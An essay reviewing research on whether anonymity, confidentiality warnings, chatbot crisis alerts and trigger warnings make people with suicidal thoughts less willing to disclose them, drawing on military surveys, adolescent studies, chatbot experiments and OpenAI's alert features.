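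*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 611 UK military personnel in Iraq and varied only whether the form was anonymous. Every other person received an anonymous form, and the rest received one that asked for their name, service number and addresses. The researchers told both groups that commanders would not see their answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

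Probable PTSD was more common on the anonymous forms than on the named ones, at 4.8% against 1.7%. Symptoms of common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety were also more common, at 22.9% against 18.1%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The PTSD result is based on only 15 people in one group and 5 in the other, and the odds ratio of 3.1 could plausibly be anything from 1.1 to 8.6. Giving a name may be enough to make people hide the problems they find most shameful, even when their answers have no consequences. The questionnaires did not measure suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show whether people hide those too.

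The table sets the three studies side by side. Each figure is the percentage of people who reported the problem.

| Group and problem | Anonymous form | Identifiable research form | Official health screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| US brigade, suicidal thoughts | 4.7 | – | 1.2 |
| US brigade, depression or PTSD | 12.1 | – | 4.2 |
| US soldiers at reassessment, suicidal thoughts | 5.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| UK personnel in Iraq, probable PTSD | 4.8 | 1.7 | – |
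| UK personnel in Iraq, common mental disorders | 22.9 | 18.1 | – |

Chatbot users differ from all of these groups. Most have an account, so they are identifiable in principle, but they type alone and no employer will read their answers. The soldiers also knew before they answered who would read the form, and the form did not change in response to their answers. Their silence is therefore evidence that people can be deterred before they disclose anything. It bears more directly on a chatbot's announced policy of alerting other people than on a banner that appears after someone has disclosed.

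### Why people say they hid suicidal thoughts

People can be as guarded about why they hide their symptoms as about the symptoms themselves. In the UK survey, 46.6% of those who answered anonymously agreed that they "would be seen as weak", compared with 34.2% of those who gave their names. Studies that ask people why they kept quiet may therefore understate the role of shame.

McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022), in *Non-disclosing youth*, surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered whether they had told the professional about the thoughts, 39% had not. The most common reason, chosen by 133 people, was concern that the information would not stay confidential.

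Of the 191 young people who had not told their professional, 133 (about 70%) gave concern about confidentiality as a reason. The paper's figure of 25.9% is much lower because it is a share of all 513 participants, including those who had disclosed and so were not asked why they had stayed silent. About a third of the 191 said they had never raised the subject because the professional never asked.

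These answers depend on the options the researchers offered, which included confidentiality but not hospitalisation. Hospitalisation came up only when people wrote in their own reasons. Of the 18 who did so, 11 described fear and the consequences of disclosing. Some people who ticked the box about confidentiality may have worried less about privacy than about what a parent or doctor would do with the information.

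The survey also can't show what would have changed their minds. Two-thirds of all participants said a guarantee of confidentiality would make them more likely to tell a professional, but they were predicting their own behavior, and only experiments that vary the guarantee can test that prediction. Participants who had disclosed rated their relationship with their therapist more highly than those who hadn't, averaging 83 against 74 on a scale from 19 to 114. They may have disclosed because they already trusted their therapist, or they may have come to trust their therapist afterwards because the therapist responded well.

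Hospitalisation comes up far more when people explain themselves in their own words. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. Of the 90 videos that gave a reason, 31 treated disclosure as something that gets punished. In 17, the person wanted to avoid hospital, and nine described being hospitalised after an honest answer. Only three mentioned confidentiality.

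Popular videos are a poor guide to how common each reason is, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "lying to my therapist" and a video about being locked up probably attracts more viewers than one about mild embarrassment. Still, people told a huge public audience what they would not tell a clinician. Roske and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to disclose to people who have no power to hospitalise you. If so, chatbots may appeal to users partly because they lack that power, and a notice that someone may be told could remove that advantage even if few users are ever reported.

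In perinatal interviews by Kobylski and colleagues, most participants feared that professionals would judge them unfit mothers, and some expected to lose their child. Others feared that a doctor would panic and commit them before trying therapy or medication. One participant told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. A screening record would show that she had disclosed, even though she had left out the most urgent part.

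Others saw no point in being honest. Some doubted that their clinicians could help, and many thought the clinicians asked only because they had to, "like a checked box," as one participant put it. A canned referral could easily give the same impression. But another participant spoke up without being asked, after seeing a notice in a clinic bathroom about how common depression is in pregnancy. Unlike a risk flag, the notice was there for everyone and implied nothing about her in particular. When she told the staff, they seemed not to know what to do.

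### When an honest answer triggers a response

The closest parallel to a risk flag in this research is a phone survey that reacts to what people report. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) studied US adults who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. They received three short surveys a day for 30 days and rated statements about suicidal thoughts from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

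A rating of 2 or higher triggered an in-app reminder of crisis resources. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or higher, a researcher tried to reach them within 12 hours to assess the risk. In the most serious cases, the researcher could ask emergency services to check on the participant. Participants learned about these procedures before they agreed to take part.

Afterwards, 94 people completed a questionnaire about the experience. Knorr and Ammerman report that participants commonly hid their suicidal thoughts or underrated them. In an earlier study they cite, participants kept completing the surveys after the researchers intervened, but often understated their suicidal intent to stay below the level that would prompt another intervention. Completion rates alone would not have revealed this underreporting.

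This is better evidence about chatbots than the military comparisons, because the response followed directly from what people reported. It still doesn't show that the on-screen reminder deterred anyone, because every participant was subject to both the reminder and the calls. When Knorr and Ammerman asked people why they had thought about hiding or understating their suicidal thoughts, the options were not wanting contact from the researchers, fear of the police, fear of involuntary hospitalisation, and "other", so anyone who disliked the reminder itself would have had to write that in.

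The effect of the calls is also hard to interpret. After someone reported unusually strong suicidal thoughts, the increase on their next survey was about 0.4 of a standard deviation smaller if a researcher had spoken to them. The conversation may have helped, but people who had just been through a risk assessment also had a reason to choose lower numbers, which would have looked like an improvement.

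The ratings might show which response people were avoiding. Someone who wanted only to avoid a call could rate active thoughts at 2, though they would still see the reminder. To avoid the reminder too, they would have to answer 1 throughout. An unusually high number of 2s would therefore suggest that people were avoiding calls, but an unusually high number of 1s would be harder to explain, because people who wanted to avoid a call might also choose 1 to be safe.

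## Do people say less when told that someone else may find out?

Everyone in the phone survey faced the same threat of a call, but other researchers have varied it. They promise some people that a conversation will stay private, warn others that it may not, and compare what the groups disclose or say they would disclose. Warnings seem to make people more guarded, but the effect ranges from slight to very large and depends on what people assume when nobody mentions privacy.

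### What a doctor's promise changes

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one recording, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The students then anonymously answered questions about how they would behave with this doctor.

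Of the students who heard nothing about confidentiality, 53% were willing to see the doctor again, compared with 62% of those promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72% of those promised complete confidentiality. Mentioning exceptions therefore lowered willingness by about ten percentage points compared with an unlimited promise. Willingness was still about nine points higher than when the doctor said nothing, although chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 8% of the time. The comparison with saying nothing may be more useful for chatbots, because a company that keeps conversations can't honestly promise that nobody will ever read them.

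The promises had less effect on disclosure. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard neither. The probability of getting a result like this by chance was 2% in Ford and colleagues' regression, but about 9% based on the raw counts alone.

These students were imagining a visit to a doctor they had heard on tape, and many may have had nothing to hide. Still, Ford and colleagues called for a better way to explain the exceptions to confidentiality, one that would not discourage teenagers from seeking care for problems a doctor would never have to report. A chatbot's notice could have the same side effect. Someone who reads that the company may act on messages about suicide might also decide not to mention an eating disorder.

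Saying nothing about confidentiality probably worked poorly because teenagers often expect a doctor to talk to their parents, so even a limited promise of confidentiality reassures them. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students in Massachusetts, found that 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

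People who already assume privacy learn nothing new from a promise of confidentiality. *The Influence of Confidentiality Conditions on the Amount of Self Disclosure* compared three confidentiality conditions in an experiment with younger adolescents. Most participants assumed that what they said was confidential unless told otherwise. Girls disclosed less often than boys in all three conditions, and the gap was widest when the conversation was not confidential.

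The same notice could have opposite effects on two chatbot users. One who thinks of the chat as a private diary would learn that it isn't, while another who suspects that staff read everything might be relieved to learn that they look only at emergencies. An experiment on chatbots would need to ask people what they believed before they saw the notice, because otherwise the two reactions could cancel out in the average.

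The average would also not show which people say less. NEJM Clinician summarises interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls in a national study of US adolescents. Boys who cited confidentiality as a reason for not seeking care were more likely than other boys to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Boys in danger may have more reason to fear exposure, or going without care may have made them worse. Either way, a notice that deterred only a few people might deter some of those who most needed to talk.

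### What a therapist has to pass on

Some limits on confidentiality apply much more often than others. A therapist may have to act if a client is in immediate danger, but this is rare. Under managed care, a US arrangement in which insurers oversee treatment, the therapist also has to give the insurer information about ordinary clients. *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients' Willingness to Self-Disclose* presented therapy clients and potential clients with descriptions of both kinds of limit. Both groups were less willing to disclose under the managed-care requirements than under the standard limits.

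If that carries over to chatbots, a company might lose more trust by letting staff or contractors read ordinary conversations than by warning of a rare emergency alert. The comparison again relied on what people said they would do. The managed-care description also involved an insurer with a financial interest in the client's answers, and many people would object to that alone.

One randomised trial, carried out in a hospital, tested something much closer to a chatbot's warning. The trial varied what teenagers were told before they answered a suicide screening questionnaire. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* reviews it along with several treatments. Of 245 teenagers seeking emergency care, 112 were in a group that expected to meet a trained member of the research staff afterwards, and 133 were in a group that did not.

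Overall, teenagers who expected a meeting did not report significantly more or fewer suicidal thoughts than those who did not, but with groups this small, the trial could easily have missed an average difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Among teenagers whose families did not receive public assistance, those who expected a meeting reported more suicidal thoughts. Among teenagers whose families did receive it, those who expected a meeting reported less aggressive and delinquent behaviour.

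Subgroup differences are often due to chance, and I would not base a policy on these. But the pattern is plausible, since teenagers who expect a sympathetic conversation have reason to say more, and those whose families have had more trouble with officials have reason to say less. It is also a rare sign that people can disclose more when promised human attention. However, the meeting was a 20-minute session with a researcher, which is much less daunting than a message to a parent.

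### When reassurance raises suspicion

A company that explains its safeguards at length to avoid deterring people can deter them more. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) found this effect in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, a report on three German experiments with promises of confidentiality in surveys.

In the largest of these studies, the researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the town of Viernheim, inviting them to take part in a survey blandly titled "Citizen 1988". Half of the letters also explained in detail that answers would be anonymous and enclosed a leaflet on data protection. Among the people the researchers could reach, 41.9% of those sent the basic letter agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those sent the extra material.

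The people who agreed in spite of the leaflet were more likely to follow through. In the end, 25.8% of the first group and 19.0% of the second returned a questionnaire. Hippler and colleagues call this difference marginally significant, but with these counts (16 of 62 and 12 of 63), chance would probably produce a difference this large more than a third of the time. So the leaflet clearly put people off agreeing, but it is unclear whether it reduced the number of completed questionnaires.

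A second experiment, with 48 students in Mannheim, helps explain the reluctance. Students who received the leaflet expected more questions that were very personal or that they would rather not answer. They also thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands, although the leaflet was meant to remove that fear. A single sentence promising anonymity had no such effect. In a canteen experiment with 159 other students, however, those who received just one sentence were less willing to take part, and those who received the full leaflet were less willing still.

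Hippler and colleagues explain this by the ordinary rules of conversation. People assume that a speaker has a reason for what she says, so if she promises secrecy when nobody has asked, they conclude that the subject is sensitive. These experiments were small and took place during a public argument in West Germany about privacy and the census, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

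About a fifth of the Viernheim voters who refused mentioned privacy as a reason. The leaflet had apparently changed people's minds, but those who had received it were no more likely to mention privacy than those who hadn't. A chatbot company that asked users why they had dropped a subject could get equally uninformative answers and wrongly conclude that its notice was harmless.

The suspicion should matter less when people already know that the subject is sensitive. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a meta-analysis of experiments with survey respondents, fits this expectation. Stronger assurances did not improve response in general, but they improved it slightly when the questions were sensitive.

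A short statement about who can read the conversation might help someone who is about to tell a chatbot that she wants to die, because she already knows the subject is sensitive. The same statement might unsettle someone who came for help with a cover letter. If the chatbot shows the statement only when a user mentions suicide, it becomes a risk flag, however kindly it is worded, because the software has to recognise the subject first and the user sees the statement appear in response to what she typed.

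### Not knowing the rules

Not telling people who may find out can also make them say less, because they guess. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) ran online focus groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. One had started seeing a university counsellor but was "very hesitant to be completely honest", because she was studying out of state and did not know the reporting laws. Other participants feared that a professional would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalised against their will.

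If the counsellor had explained that most suicidal thoughts don't lead to hospital, the student might have opened up, or she might have learned that her own thoughts were serious enough to put her there and become more sure about staying silent. Focus groups can't show which would have happened. The researchers also excluded people who had recently felt an intense desire to die, who might weigh the risk differently.

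*A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, reports that young patients tend to know that confidentiality has limits but not which subjects a doctor may raise with their parents. In one study it cites, most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. Even brief conversations about it appear to make them more willing to disclose, which is consistent with the Californian trial, where the limited promise did better.

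Knowing the rules can also deter people from disclosing, if the rules are bad enough. Mandatory reporting laws require certain professionals to inform the authorities about abuse. In *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed US survivors of partner violence. More than a third had not asked someone for help because that person might have to report the abuse. Most of those whose request for help led to a report felt that the report had made their situation worse.

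Those survivors had good reasons for caution. An abuser who learns of a report may retaliate, and a survivor can lose control over when to leave. Explaining such a law more clearly would not reassure them. Better wording could only fix deterrence that comes from misunderstanding.

How a professional breaks confidentiality may matter as much as whether they do. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, the barrier to disclosure that adolescents chose most often was fear that a health care provider would tell a parent. Those who had no say in a past breach thought they were less likely to disclose in future, and had worse relationships with their parents. Families that already got on badly may have had more of these breaches, so the breaches may not be the cause. But a teenager could plausibly learn from such a breach to disclose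 less.

Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' focus groups imagined a text-message service that would help them make a safety plan. Some thought they might tell an automated program more than they would a helpline worker, if it kept them anonymous and explained any limits to confidentiality. One worried that the messages could be traced to her through her phone number. The researchers recommend explaining privacy at several points before and during use. The German experiments suggest keeping each explanation short.

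### When the listener is a machine

Part of the appeal of a chatbot is that nobody seems to be listening. Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's only a computer* by having participants talk about themselves to a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. They led some participants to believe that software ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it.

People who thought they were talking to software reported less fear of disclosing and made less effort to give a good impression than people who thought a hidden human operator was listening. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This suggests that chatbot users would disclose less if told that a human may review what they write. The parallel isn't exact, because a hidden operator listens to everything as it happens, while a reviewer might see a few messages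 later, or never.

The same researchers later studied service members, who hide symptoms for the reasons shown in the Army comparisons. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017) found that troops back from a year in Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on either the official health form or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger sample showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant.

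Anonymity can't explain why the virtual interviewer did better than an anonymous form. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, since the interviewer could respond in ways that a form can't. If they are right, a chatbot that responds well might recover some of the disclosure lost to a privacy notice. The interviewer's result is also slightly at odds with the survey by Alsaad and colleagues, in which people expected to tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor, though they were only imagining the consultation.

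In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested whether telling people that a chatbot will remember or forget them affects how they feel about disclosing to it. They had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and broken relationships, in random order. For half of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would forget the conversation. For the rest, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember them, and on the second day it displayed the earlier chat.

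The promise to forget made people more comfortable disclosing, but only at the start. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people rated their comfort in disclosing at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. When they discussed loneliness on the second day, after an easy chat about hobbies, the difference largely disappeared. With hobbies first, people also enjoyed talking to the companion more and were keener to continue.

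People rated their own honesty about the same with the stranger (6.6) as with the companion (6.5), but nearly everyone was close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. One participant with the companion admitted to keeping some answers vague, which people can do without thinking of themselves as dishonest. Participants wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues chose not to read what people wrote, so the word counts are the only evidence of behaviour.

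The experiment had no condition without a promise about memory, so the promise to forget may have reassured people, or the promise to remember may have put them off. The words "stranger" and "companion" may also have had an effect. The researchers recorded the conversations in both conditions, so the promise to forget wasn't entirely true. A commercial chatbot couldn't honestly promise to forget if it stores chats or, like ChatGPT, writes notes about signs of risk for use in later ones. People who know about such notes would be closer to the companion condition, but with a far more sensitive subject than loneliness.

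### The alerts that chatbots now send

Companies have meanwhile built ways to alert someone else when a chat suggests danger. OpenAI's main schemes differ in who gets the alert and how much say the user has.

Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose the person who may be told, is probably the least likely to deter anyone. But it seems unlikely to reach many people who hide their suicidal thoughts from every friend and relative, since they have little reason to register one of them. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, adds that the setup may be difficult for someone in a crisis. People would do better to set it up when they are well, but those who do may already have been fairly open.

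We would therefore learn little about deterrence by comparing users who have a trusted contact with those who don't. Users with a contact might disclose more despite the warnings because they already tend to confide in others. OpenAI could learn much more by randomly inviting some users to set up a contact and comparing everyone invited with everyone who wasn't.

Parental alerts leave the young person less choice. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025 for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. If the software detects possible signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may contact the parent by email, text message or phone notification. A teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, but the parent is notified if they do. Adolescents often fear that a provider will tell a parent, so of all the alerts, this one seems the most likely to keep people quiet.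 A teenager could also avoid triggering an alert by logging out or using another chatbot.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer threats against other people to law enforcement, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent.

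Few users are likely to know these distinctions. A person who has heard that ChatGPT reports people to the police may assume it would report her too, and she may see nothing on the screen to correct that. The student with the university counsellor was in a similar position. If users do assume this, a policy of not calling the police does little to encourage disclosure unless they know about it and believe it.

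### Whether a chatbot should tell anyone

Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, makes the clearest argument against such alerts. In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), she predicts that "far fewer suicidal people will confide" in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other people. She thinks confiding in a chatbot is better than being entirely alone with suicidal thoughts. Her argument applies only to a chatbot that doesn't encourage suicide or give advice on it, and whose responses support staying alive.

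Freedenthal wrote the essay in response to the suicide of Sophie Rottenberg in February 2025, at age 29. Rottenberg's parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she had begun to speak of depression. But according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had not told them, her best friend or her therapist that she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT, which she had asked to act as a therapist called Harry. Months later, the friend found the nearly 1,800-page conversation on Rottenberg's laptop.

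ChatGPT suggested that she call the 988 lifeline, see a professional and confide in people she loved. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the lifeline. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human trained to assess the risk and get them to care. When a chatbot only suggests help, the person has to make that connection themselves, though they are the least able to do so.

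Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If Rottenberg would otherwise have told someone, the chatbot took away a chance to save her, and a warning that drove her away from it might have helped. But if she would have told no one else, an alert could only have come from the chatbot.

Freedenthal doubts the first possibility, partly from experience. At 25, decades before ChatGPT, she hid her own suicidal thoughts from her parents so that they would not blame themselves. She points out that people have always confided in diaries and unsent letters, and that about two-thirds of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the week before. These facts show that people keep such secrets without chatbots, but they don't rule out that chatbots add to the secrecy. Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies at any hour, which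 could make a friend seem less necessary.

Readers of the essay were similarly divided. A woman whose husband had died by suicide wrote that ChatGPT saved her life because she could say she was suicidal without someone calling the police. Another reader objected that chatbots don't meet Freedenthal's minimum conditions, since they have given people dangerous advice. Freedenthal replied that adults should be able to confide in a chatbot once it meets those conditions. There may have been no such chatbot when Rottenberg used one.

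The experiments don't settle how many people "far fewer" would be. In the Californian trial, where the students had nothing at stake, adding exceptions to the doctor's promise reduced willingness to return by about a seventh, from 72% to 62%. US soldiers, who thought their careers were at stake, reported suicidal thoughts 70% less often on an official form than on a research form that identified them. A notice that a chatbot may tell someone's mother could have an effect anywhere between these two, though I would guess it would be closer to the soldiers' result for people who are hiding something from their mothers.

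Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on both how many people they deter and how much they help some of those who keep talking. Suppose 100 people would confide in a chatbot that never told anyone, and each would get one unit of benefit. If alerts lead 20 of them to say nothing, those people lose 20 units. If reviewers then contact someone about 5% of the remaining 80, they send four alerts, which must each do five times as much good as a conversation, on average, to make up the loss. If 50 people say nothing instead, the average alert must do 20 times as much good as a conversation.

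An alert that prevents a death would easily meet either standard, but a vague message to a friend who doesn't know how to respond might not. One participant in the focus groups had been told "you just want attention" after mentioning her mental health, and a contact who reacted that way to an alert could do harm. Supporters of alerts need evidence that the people who receive them usually respond well. So far, there is more evidence about whether people fear being reported than about what happens after a chatbot reports them.

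The calculation also assumes that people in the most danger are as likely to keep talking as everyone else. If they are the first to stop, reviewers will see fewer of the cases in which an alert could save a life. And if Reiley is right about substitution, some of the lost conversations were doing harm, so losing them is a benefit. Freedenthal's argument therefore holds only if most people who stop confiding in a chatbot would then confide in no one, and Reiley's holds only if a fair number of them would turn to a person instead.

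A company could avoid the dilemma at first by sending alerts without warning users. The first few people would have no reason to hold back, and reviewers might reach someone like Rottenberg in time. But people would soon hear about the alerts, from the news or from someone whose family had received a call, and then they could no longer trust even a chatbot that showed no notice. The adolescents who had no say in a breach of confidentiality expected to disclose less the next time.

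## Do trigger warnings and content labels make people avoid a subject?

Many labels mark a subject as sensitive without warning that someone may be told about a disclosure, but people might still avoid the subject. Researchers have tested this mostly with trigger warnings, which are statements at the start of a text or video that it contains potentially distressing material. Supporters hope that these warnings let vulnerable people avoid such material, while critics complain that they teach people to avoid it. Most experiments have not found that the warnings cause avoidance, but their participants were readers and viewers with nothing to disclose.

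### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see a warning or no warning, then give everyone the same upsetting passage, photograph or film. They ask how anxious or upset people feel before the material and again afterwards. Any extra distress the warned group feels before the material is called anticipatory affect. Some experiments also measure avoidance by letting people skip the material or choose something milder. Others test how well people understood what they read.

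Charles, Hare-Duke and colleagues (2022), in *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, describe an early trial in which 133 people read disturbing passages with warnings and 137 read them without. The warned group reported more anxiety. But the trial excluded anyone who had been through an extremely distressing event, and so left out the people the warnings are meant for. This removed about half of those who started the trial, according to *Trigger warnings are trivially helpful at reducing negative affect* (Sanson and colleagues, 2019). Sanson and colleagues ran six experiments of their own and found that warnings made almost no difference, whether or not people had a history of trauma.

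### What the combined results show

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled 12 reports covering more than 7,000 people. It expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The table takes the effects from Life in Mind's identically titled summary of the 2022 preprint and the numbers of studies from *Caution*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

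| Outcome | Studies | Effect (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after the warning, before the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Only the first effect is clearly different from zero. An effect of 0.43 means that a randomly chosen person who was warned would be more anxious than a randomly chosen person who wasn't about 62% of the time, though the interval is wide and the true figure could be anywhere from 53% to 71%. So people did react to the warnings, and some studies also found changes in heart rate, but the extra anxiety didn't alter how people felt once they had seen the material.

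The result on avoidance is less certain than the headlines suggest. If the true effect were 0.21, at the edge of the interval, warnings could raise the share of people who skip the material from 15% to about 20%. Bridgland and colleagues call the findings mixed, because warnings had no effect in some studies and increased engagement in others. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings, which researchers call a "forbidden fruit" effect.

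The study conditions also favoured carrying on after a warning, since someone who signs up for a study of upsetting films has usually accepted that she may see one. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, an appraisal by suicide prevention researchers, adds that the participants were mostly Western adults who took part in a single session. Those researchers work with young people, many of whom have told them they want warnings before posts about suicide and self-harm. Warnings could be worth having as a courtesy even if they don't change anyone's behaviour.

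### Trauma survivors, and people outside the laboratory

The meta-analysis can't cleanly compare trauma survivors with everyone else, because almost every sample included survivors. *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*, a Heterodox Academy piece by the same researchers, reports that 142 of the 144 effect sizes came from samples that included survivors, and some came from survivors alone. The overall results therefore apply to survivors reasonably well, but they may hide differences by severity. Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis (2024), in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, note research in which warnings made people with probable PTSD more anxious about the material itself.

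In a trial with 451 trauma survivors, which Charles and colleagues summarise, warnings strengthened people's sense that trauma was central to who they were. This may be more relevant to disclosure. No one has tested whether banners have a similar effect, but a banner about suicide could conceivably make someone who had mentioned a passing suicidal thought see it as more central to who she was. She might then take the thought more seriously or object to how the banner described her.

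Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week of the trigger warnings they saw online. Nearly 90% of those who saw one chose to view the content, most often out of curiosity. People with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it than anyone else. In PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, lead author Victoria Bridgland raises the objection that volunteers in a laboratory feel obliged to look. That objection doesn't apply to the diary study, which followed people outside the laboratory.

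However, the diary has no comparison with similar posts that had no warning, so it can't show how many more people would have looked without one. It also depends on people remembering to record what they scrolled past, and a post avoided in half a second is easy to forget.

People expect warnings to affect them more than the experiments suggest they do. Sevincer and colleagues asked 198 German students who did not know about the meta-analysis what they thought warnings did. Of these, 48% believed a warning would lead them to avoid material, and 71% believed it would lead others to. Chatbot users surveyed about a banner may likewise overestimate how much it would put them off, and overestimate its effect on other people even more. By contrast, the German voters put off by a data protection leaflet seemed unaware of its effect.

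A newer trial conflicts with part of the meta-analysis. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports that Willems and colleagues randomly assigned 143 adults to a detailed warning, a vague warning or an ordinary age restriction before a violent 12-minute film. The two warned groups were no more anxious before the film than the age-restriction group. But with about 48 people per group, the trial had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 between any two groups. The age restriction may also have worked as a mild warning, which would have reduced any difference.

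Over the next three days, people who had seen the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had seen the detailed one. Willems and colleagues suggest that people given a vague warning expect a threat but don't know what it is, so they stay on the lookout for it. Crisis banners are often similarly vague, because users seldom learn from them what triggered the banner or whether anyone has read the message. But the finding comes from one small trial, and Bridgland and colleagues found little difference between vague and specific warnings across the earlier studies.

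### Screens that people choose to uncover

Instagram blurs some images and shows a short warning, which the user can tap through to see the image. These sensitive-content screens are closer to a risk flag than a warning at the top of an essay is, because the platform adds them and they interrupt the user.

The experiments in *A nervous wait* (2023) used a mock Instagram feed. In the first, 263 Americans scrolled for five minutes through pleasant, neutral and unpleasant images, with screens covering the unpleasant ones. On average, they uncovered 70.7% of the covered images, and 51.7% of people uncovered every one they came across. These figures exclude 34 people who said they uncovered images because they thought the task required it.

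The screens kept almost 30% of the unpleasant images out of sight, since everyone would have seen every image without them. Most reports of this research instead stress how many people looked. Screens seem to make no difference to half of users, who uncovered everything, but a considerable difference to the rest, who uncovered only about 39% of their images. The experiment can't show whether the second group was responding to the warning or just didn't want to make another click. A pop-up that a chatbot user has to dismiss before typing would raise the same problem.

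Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, showed people a series of warning screens and found that the screens did not deter vulnerable users. Bridgland's thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?*, suggests that people with mental health problems may even be the least likely to be deterred. Bridgland also worked on the meta-analysis and the diary study, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, who often use similar methods.

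The screens also raised anxiety on their own. In the second experiment in *A nervous wait*, 203 people saw pleasant and neutral images but could not uncover the unpleasant ones, which were hidden by either a warning screen or a plain grey mask. People who saw the warning screens became more anxious. In the third experiment, people who saw the images after a warning fared no better emotionally than people who saw them without one.

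More detailed warnings don't necessarily help. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens*, a short description of the hidden image left anxiety about the same, while a detailed description raised it. This seems to conflict with the trial by Willems and colleagues, in which the detailed warning did better than the vague one. But they measured memories over several days, while the screen experiments measured anxiety at the time. A detailed description could make people more anxious at first and still leave them less troubled later.

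Most people in these experiments had no particular history with the subject, but 95% of the 5,294 people surveyed in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) had self-harmed. When shown an example of a censored post, 91.5% of respondents said they would be likely or very likely to click on it.

A warning that mentioned self-harm divided respondents. 36.5% said it would make them more likely to click, 35.0% said less likely, and the rest said it would make no difference. An experiment that reported only the average could have found no effect even if about seven in ten participants changed their behaviour. These were predictions, though, and the German students show how far off such predictions can be. About three-quarters of the respondents who had self-harmed said that seeing such material had led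 them to do it more severely, so many had reason to fear it. Avoiding a post could be good for them, but avoiding a conversation about how they felt might not be.

### When the material is your own

In nearly all of this research, someone other than the participants produced the upsetting material. In one exception, researchers warned people before asking them to recall a bad memory of their own. The warning made people feel worse beforehand but did not make the first recall more distressing, according to PsyPost's *Trigger warnings might prolong the aversive aspects of negative memories*. At a second session, people who had been warned still felt a greater impact from the event than those who had not.

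This experiment is the closest that trigger-warning research comes to studying disclosure. It suggests that a warning can affect how people feel about their own experiences, perhaps for longer than one session. But a researcher asked the participants to recall the memory, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have kept it to themselves if given the choice.

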